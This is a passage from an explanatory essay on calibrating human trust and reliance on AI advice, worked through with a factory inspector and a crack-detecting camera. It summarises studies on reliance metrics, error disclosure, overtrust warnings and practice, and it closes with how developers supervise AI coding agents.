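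When the researchers removed the routes in a second experiment, majority support affected both trust and the choice of mode, so other people's opinions had more influence on behaviour when participants could see less.

Repetition can also make a reputation last. A report heard once loses influence as outcomes accumulate. If Ruth treats her supervisor's figure of 95% as worth ten outcomes and watches eight castings a day, the figure makes up 20% of her evidence after a five-day week and about 2% after ten weeks. But if the supervisor repeats the figure every morning and Ruth treats each repetition as worth two new outcomes, reports make up 20% of her evidence for as long as the repetition continues. If the camera is right 80% of the time, her estimate of its accuracy then settles at 83%. The constant display of stated accuracy in the speed-dating experiments may have had a similar effect.

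Ruth should discount these repetitions, because her supervisor has learned nothing new since the first morning. Reports from colleagues are harder to discount because some of them contain new evidence. Suppose Piotr has seen the camera judge ten castings, all correctly, while Ruth has seen it judge seven out of ten correctly. Pooling their records gives 17 out of 20, or 85%. But if Piotr also tells three colleagues, and each of them recommends the camera to Ruth, she may think that four people have each seen it judge ten different castings correctly. She then arrives at 47 out of 50, or 94%.

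A majority opinion can therefore rest on one person's ten castings. Ruth could avoid the mistake by asking her colleagues how they know, but she can't learn that from a number alone, such as "I'd say 95%". Guo and colleagues' propagation model has the same weakness, because it doesn't account for what a report is based on.

Distrust can spread in the same way, and it may be harder to reverse. If Ruth's colleagues praise the camera too highly, they will use it more, and its errors will give them reasons to reconsider as long as somebody tests the castings. But if they all stop using it after a few bad mornings, they will get no new evidence that could change their minds, and new inspectors will hear from everyone on the shift, including people who have never used the camera, that it doesn't work.

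## From calibrated trust to good reliance decisions

Suppose Ruth has watched the camera for months and knows that it judges 80% of castings correctly, so her trust is calibrated. She judges only 70% correctly herself, so she lets the camera decide every casting. She gets 80% right this way, but could get 85% right with the same camera.

The camera does much better on some castings than on others. Routine castings with flat surfaces make up 60% of the work, and it judges 95% of them correctly. The rest have ribs that throw shadows, and it is right about only 57.5% of these hard castings. Ruth can turn a casting in her hands, so the shadows don't bother her, and she is right 70% of the time on both kinds. The table shows how many castings in 100 she would get right:

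| What Ruth does | Routine (60) | Hard (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every casting herself | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Always follows the camera | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Follows it only on routine castings | 57 | 28 | 85 |

She could not learn to do this from the camera's reputation or its overall record. A camera that judged 80% of every kind of casting correctly would have the same test score and the same record, but she would do worse by judging its ribbed castings herself. She needs separate records for flat and ribbed castings, which she can keep only once she suspects that ribs matter.

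She also has to tell hard castings from routine ones fairly well. Taking a hard casting back from the camera raises her expected score by 0.125, but taking back a routine one lowers it by 0.25. If she recognises all 40 hard castings but mistakes 20 of the 60 routine ones for hard, the gains and losses cancel out, and her expected score is the same as if she followed the camera every time.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

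To measure how well people choose when to follow advice, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the same before-and-after answers as the switch fraction, but also consider who was right. They calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it, divided by all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right.
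- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept their answer, divided by all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong.

Both ratios leave out the cases in which the advice matches the person's first answer. If Ruth's errors are independent of the camera's, they will both be right about 56 castings in 100 and both wrong about 6. The camera alone will be right about 24, and Ruth alone about 14. As long as she never abandons an answer that the camera shares,

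correct final answers = 56 + 24 × RAIR + 14 × RSR.

| What Ruth does | RAIR | RSR | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the camera | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Always follows the camera | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it only on routine castings | 0.71 | 0.85 | 85 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 1 | 1 | 94 |

In the first three rows, RAIR and RSR add up to 1. This is true of anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, because they accept both equally often. A sum above 1 means that the person can tell them apart to some extent.

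This helps to interpret an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's verdict on each review, and half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Without highlighting, people had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. These add up to only about 1.01, so people switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice (28% and 30%). They mostly kept their own answers, so the high RSR is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, which is some evidence that they could tell right advice from wrong.

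Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person, advised by the AI, does better than either does alone. By this definition, Ruth relies on the camera appropriately if she follows it only on routine castings, but not if she always follows it. The definition works only if the AI's errors follow a pattern that people can recognise. If the camera's errors were random, following it every time would be the best Ruth could do, yet it would not count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should always follow the better party when errors are random, and they limit their definition to systematic errors. They also cite Talone (2019), who covers both kinds of error by defining appropriate reliance as the pattern of reliance most likely to give the best joint performance.

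The mix of cases matters too. The AI was right about 86% of hotel reviews in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts would be wrong. On these reviews, people with highlighting got 56% right, compared with 54% for people working alone and 50% for the AI, so they met the definition. If they kept the same RAIR and RSR on ordinary reviews, and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would get about 67% right, compared with 86% if they always followed the AI.

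*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a person and a machine work together, their joint accuracy typically falls between the person's and the machine's.

Many researchers use a simpler measure that ignores the first answer and counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found it in ten of their 22 studies. It has the same flaw as the agreement fraction, and would count Ruth as overrelying on six castings in every 100 even if she never looked at the camera's verdicts.

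### Confidence in one's own ability

To choose well, Ruth also needs some idea of how accurate she is. If she knows the camera's accuracy on each kind of casting, a rough idea is enough, because any estimate of her own accuracy between 57.5% and 95% leads her to the best plan. If she thinks she is right 97% of the time, she judges every casting herself and gets 70% right, and if she thinks she is right half of the time, she leaves them all to the camera and gets 80% right. But if she knows only the camera's overall accuracy, she leaves them all to the camera even when she knows her own accuracy exactly.

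*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two studies of self-confidence. In an experiment with 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on an AI. Ma and colleagues found that people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally and performed better with it. Techniques for calibrating self-confidence include thinking in bets and considering how things might have turned out differently. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), earlier research found that such techniques can improve reliance but are not enough by themselves.

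*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that when people work with an AI, their confidence in themselves can also move towards the confidence the AI displays. This can make their self-confidence more or less accurate, depending on where it starts. Suppose Ruth is right 70% of the time but feels 80% sure of her answers, and the camera shows 95% confidence. If her confidence rises to 85%, it is further from her actual accuracy. If Piotr is right 60% of the time but feels only 50% sure, the same five-point rise brings his confidence closer to his accuracy.

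*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics* found that advice from a generative AI made people more confident in themselves and the AI, although they did too little to check the advice. In one of its studies, people who asked for advice were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A second study found that seeing advice did not have this effect, so the researchers suspect that the effect comes from choosing to rely on the AI.

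*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes influencing people's self-confidence to reduce over- and under-reliance. This could work with Ruth, but if the plant lowered her confidence below her real accuracy to make her use the camera more, she would also be more likely to defer to it on the ribbed castings.

### Telling people about errors

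An obvious way to improve reliance is to tell people what kinds of errors a system makes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. An automated system drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. Everyone used the system at two settings, one of which gave twice as many false alarms but missed fewer mines. The researchers told half the participants about the false alarms before each block of 100 images.

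| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found, out of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Images judged correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| "No mine" results that were right | 80% | 88% |

The informed group trusted the system more than the uninformed group did, but the researchers found no difference in trust between the two settings. They had expected less trust in the setting with more false alarms. Both settings had the same overall accuracy, so equal trust may have been correct. But people should have been most careful to check "no mine" results at the first setting and alarms at the second. A questionnaire about overall trust can't show whether they did.

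Uninformed people were more inclined to report a mine when the system was set to give more false alarms, while informed people showed no significant change. Knowing about the false alarms may have made people less likely to go along with them, but it did not significantly improve their ability to find mines. On average, participants judged 81% and 82% of images correctly with the system's help, and 84% in a later block without it.

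The information participants received was also poor. The published script tells them to expect a false alarm in 24% or 12% of trials, but these were the rates for images without a mine, which made up only half of the trials, so the script doubled the overall rates. The script also appears to say that the system may detect "fewer" mines in the setting with more false alarms, when it detected more. People who heard this account still trusted the system more than people who heard nothing, so they may have been responding to the openness rather than the figures.

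Even if Ruth knew the camera's correct error rates, she would also need to know how common cracks are to judge how much to believe an alarm. Half of the sonar images contained a mine, and 79% of the alarms in the second setting were right. If the camera had the same error rates but only one casting in 100 were cracked, about 4% of its alarms would be right. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research test whether telling people the share of alarms that are right helps more.

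Disclosure can also increase reliance on good and bad advice alike. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and tell similar animals apart with the help of real machine learning models. Short videos explained how a model worked, what data it was trained on, how accurate it was on that type of image, and what probabilities or counts it had calculated for the images in question. All four types of information led people to follow both right and wrong recommendations more often. People followed wrong recommendations even when the probabilities showed that the model was unsure, and even on tasks they usually got right alone. Ruth might therefore need more than a sheet listing the camera's accuracy on flat and ribbed castings.

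Explanations of individual recommendations have a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people were no better at spotting wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. In a 301-person experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

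Explanations that people can check seem more promising. In the question-answering study *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. If the camera marks the line it classifies as a crack, Ruth can check it with her fingernail. But a mark can help her only with false alarms, because the camera doesn't mark the cracks it misses.

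### Warning people when they rely too much

A system could warn people only when they seem to be making a mistake, instead of telling everybody about errors in advance. Okamura and Yamada developed a method for this that uses four probabilities. P_auto is the agent's probability of success, and P_man is the person's. P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto, and P_self is their estimate of P_man.

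- Overtrust: P_trust > P_self, although P_man > P_auto.
- Undertrust: P_trust < P_self, although P_man < P_auto.

The system can infer whom people consider better from the tasks they delegate. It then needs only a separate estimate of who is actually better.

In their experiment with the simulated drone, Okamura and Yamada assumed that people were worse than the automatic inspection in good weather and better in bad. This was true: in good weather, people who inspected the road images themselves were right about 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the drone, and in bad weather they were right about 86% of the time, compared with 50%. The programme flagged each choice of "Auto" in bad weather. It gave a warning if the current choice and at least one of the previous two were flagged, so a single slip did not trigger one.

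The weather was good for the first six inspections, and then a thunderstorm began. Five groups received different warnings or none. The table compares the six inspections in good weather with inspections 10 to 15, during the storm. Sensitivity measures how well the inspections distinguished potholes from undamaged road, with 0 meaning not at all.

| Warning | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, storm | Sensitivity, storm |
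|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 0.92 |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 |

People without a warning did not significantly change their behaviour when the storm began, although they could hear the thunder and see on an on-screen gauge that the drone's reliability had fallen. All four groups with warnings did more inspections manually, but only the written warning led to significantly more manual inspections and higher sensitivity than no warning.

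Overall accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written warning and 60% without any warning, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Simple arithmetic predicts a gap of about this size. If people inspect 63% of places manually and are right 86% of the time, and the drone is right half of the time on the rest, total accuracy is 73%. With 22% manual inspections, it is 58%. The groups had only 18 to 29 members each, so the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real improvement. The groups also excluded 78 of the 194 people who started, because they did not complete enough inspections, mostly after flying the drone off course.

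The results don't show whether people recalibrated their trust or simply obeyed the warning. Okamura and Yamada could have found out by letting the storm pass. People who understood that the weather was the problem would have gone back to automatic inspection, while people who had only learned that "Auto" brings a warning might have avoided it. The experiment also didn't test the rule for undertrust.

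A more basic limitation is that the method requires the system to identify when the person is better. If Ruth's plant knew this for every casting, it could send the ribbed ones to her automatically. A warning makes more sense if the plant's estimates are rough, or if Ruth has information about a casting that the system lacks.

Ruth may also have a good reason, such as a long queue, to delegate a casting she would judge better herself. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying P_man by a factor that reflects how much a person wants to do the task. With a factor of 0.8, Ruth's 70% on ribbed castings would count as 56%, which is below the camera's 57.5%, so she would get no warning. They haven't tested this adjustment, and someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to save Ruth's time.

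Other experiments have tried to make people think harder before they accept advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis report that cognitive forcing and second opinions improved reliance. They found no effect from showing the AI's uncertainty or from explanations based on examples or on the features of a case. Twenty of their 22 studies used novices, so experienced inspectors like Ruth might respond differently.

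### Practice with feedback

Ruth could also learn when to follow the camera by practising on castings whose condition the plant already knows. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that learning helps. In its experiment, 100 people classified images with an AI's advice, and example images used as explanations helped people learn the task. People who had learned more were better at rejecting wrong advice, and with enough learning they were also better at accepting right advice. Part of this link may exist because people who learn quickly are also good at judging advice.

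These people were learning to classify images, whereas Ruth already knows how to inspect castings and has to learn where the camera fails. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with coloured mathematics problems is a closer parallel. Most people in it learned from feedback to give problems of one colour to the human and problems of the other colour to the AI. But they could see from the colours which problems belonged together, while Ruth would have to notice the ribs herself.

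A practice session for Ruth could use 100 pressure-tested castings, mixed in the same proportions as in her normal work. She would judge each casting, see the camera's verdict, answer again and then see the test result. A running score would show how well she and the camera were doing on each kind of casting. Her first answers would show her how well she judges castings alone, and the plant could use both sets of answers to calculate her RAIR and RSR. Researchers could test this proposal by giving another group the same castings with only an overall score.

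The session can't be much shorter than 100 castings. Of those, 40 will be hard, and Ruth has about an 85% chance of beating the camera on the hard ones. With 25 castings, only ten will be hard and her chance falls to about 64%, so she would often learn the wrong lesson from the practice.

The camera will also fail on only about three of the 60 routine castings. If the plant wants to show her more of these failures, it should show them separately and tell her that they are rare. Mixing extra failures into the session, as was reasonable in the hotel-review experiment, could teach her what the failures look like but would leave her with far too low an opinion of the camera.

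### When the model changes

What Ruth has learned from practice can become out of date overnight if the manufacturer replaces the camera's software. Her record then describes a different agent, so she can no longer treat it as her own observation of the current one. It is still useful evidence, but in effect it is now a reputation, like a report from someone else.

Suppose the new version is right about 80% of routine castings and 90% of hard ones. Its overall accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise an improvement. But if Ruth continues to follow the camera only on routine castings, she will get 48 routine castings and 28 hard ones right, a total of 76, down from 85 with the old version. She should now follow the camera on every casting.

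How quickly she finds this out depends on how much weight she gives to the old record. Say she has seen the old version judge 80 hard castings and get 46 right. If she adds the new results to the old ones, she needs to see about 50 more hard castings before her estimate of the AI's accuracy passes her own accuracy of 70%. If she counts the old record as only eight castings, she needs about five. She should give the old record more weight after a small repair than after a complete replacement, so she has to know what the manufacturer changed, or at least that it changed something.

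Earlier experiments suggest that people may adjust too slowly. In Hafızoğlu and Sen's Game of Trust, people who had played with an untrustworthy agent kept doing extra work with a different one. In Okamura and Yamada's experiment, participants who received no warnings kept relying on the drone in the storm. An update to the camera could be even harder to notice, because the camera would look the same and might have the same name.

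The plant could find out for itself by keeping images of castings it has already pressure-tested and running each new version on them before Ruth uses it. Separate scores for flat and ribbed castings would show within minutes that her old rule no longer worked. This would catch changes only on the kinds of castings in the collection, so the plant would still need to pressure-test some new ones.

### How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

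Programmers who use an AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands, similarly have to decide which of its actions to check. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, this rises to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%.

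These two changes are compatible, because a user who no longer approves each action can stop a bad one only by interrupting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Experienced users may therefore be replacing one form with another instead of supervising less.

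The figures don't show whether experienced users rely on the agent more appropriately. That depends on how often they interrupted it when it was making a mistake and how often they did so when it wasn't. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed. And Anthropic notes, in a text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that the agent asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

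The study also found that the longest periods of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users carried their habits over from one model to the next. If they had judged each new model from scratch, these periods might have become suddenly shorter or longer when it came out. However, an average over so many users could hide large changes in both directions.

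*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids the problem of users dropping out by comparing the same people over time. It analyses 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten proposed changes. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and they report that approval rose and scrutiny declined. They call this habituation, but it could also be a reasonable response if the agents' code improved or if reviewers learned which changes were safe.

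High approval rates are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are dangerous. At that approval rate, users refuse 30, which may include all 10 dangerous ones. If they refuse at random, they will probably catch none. Anthropic uses the figure to argue for letting the agent run with fewer interruptions, which is how it wants people to use its product.

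Supervision also takes effort. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had decreased. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that this leads people to approve code they don't fully understand.

They also propose several changes to the agents. An agent could confirm the goal before it starts, show which files it is about to change, and save checkpoints so that users can undo its mistakes. Checkpoints would help even people whose trust is badly calibrated, because they reduce the harm from relying on the agent when it is wrong. The plant could do something similar by holding back each day's castings until the next morning. But an agent can't take back an email it has sent, and checkpoints are useful only if somebody notices the mistake.

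Only 20% of the developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them, and the researchers recommend that teams do so and review the logs alongside the code. A log would also give a team a record that it can divide by type of task, as Ruth needs for her castings. The team could then see, for example, that an agent rarely makes mistakes when it writes tests but often does when it changes a database, and check the database changes first.
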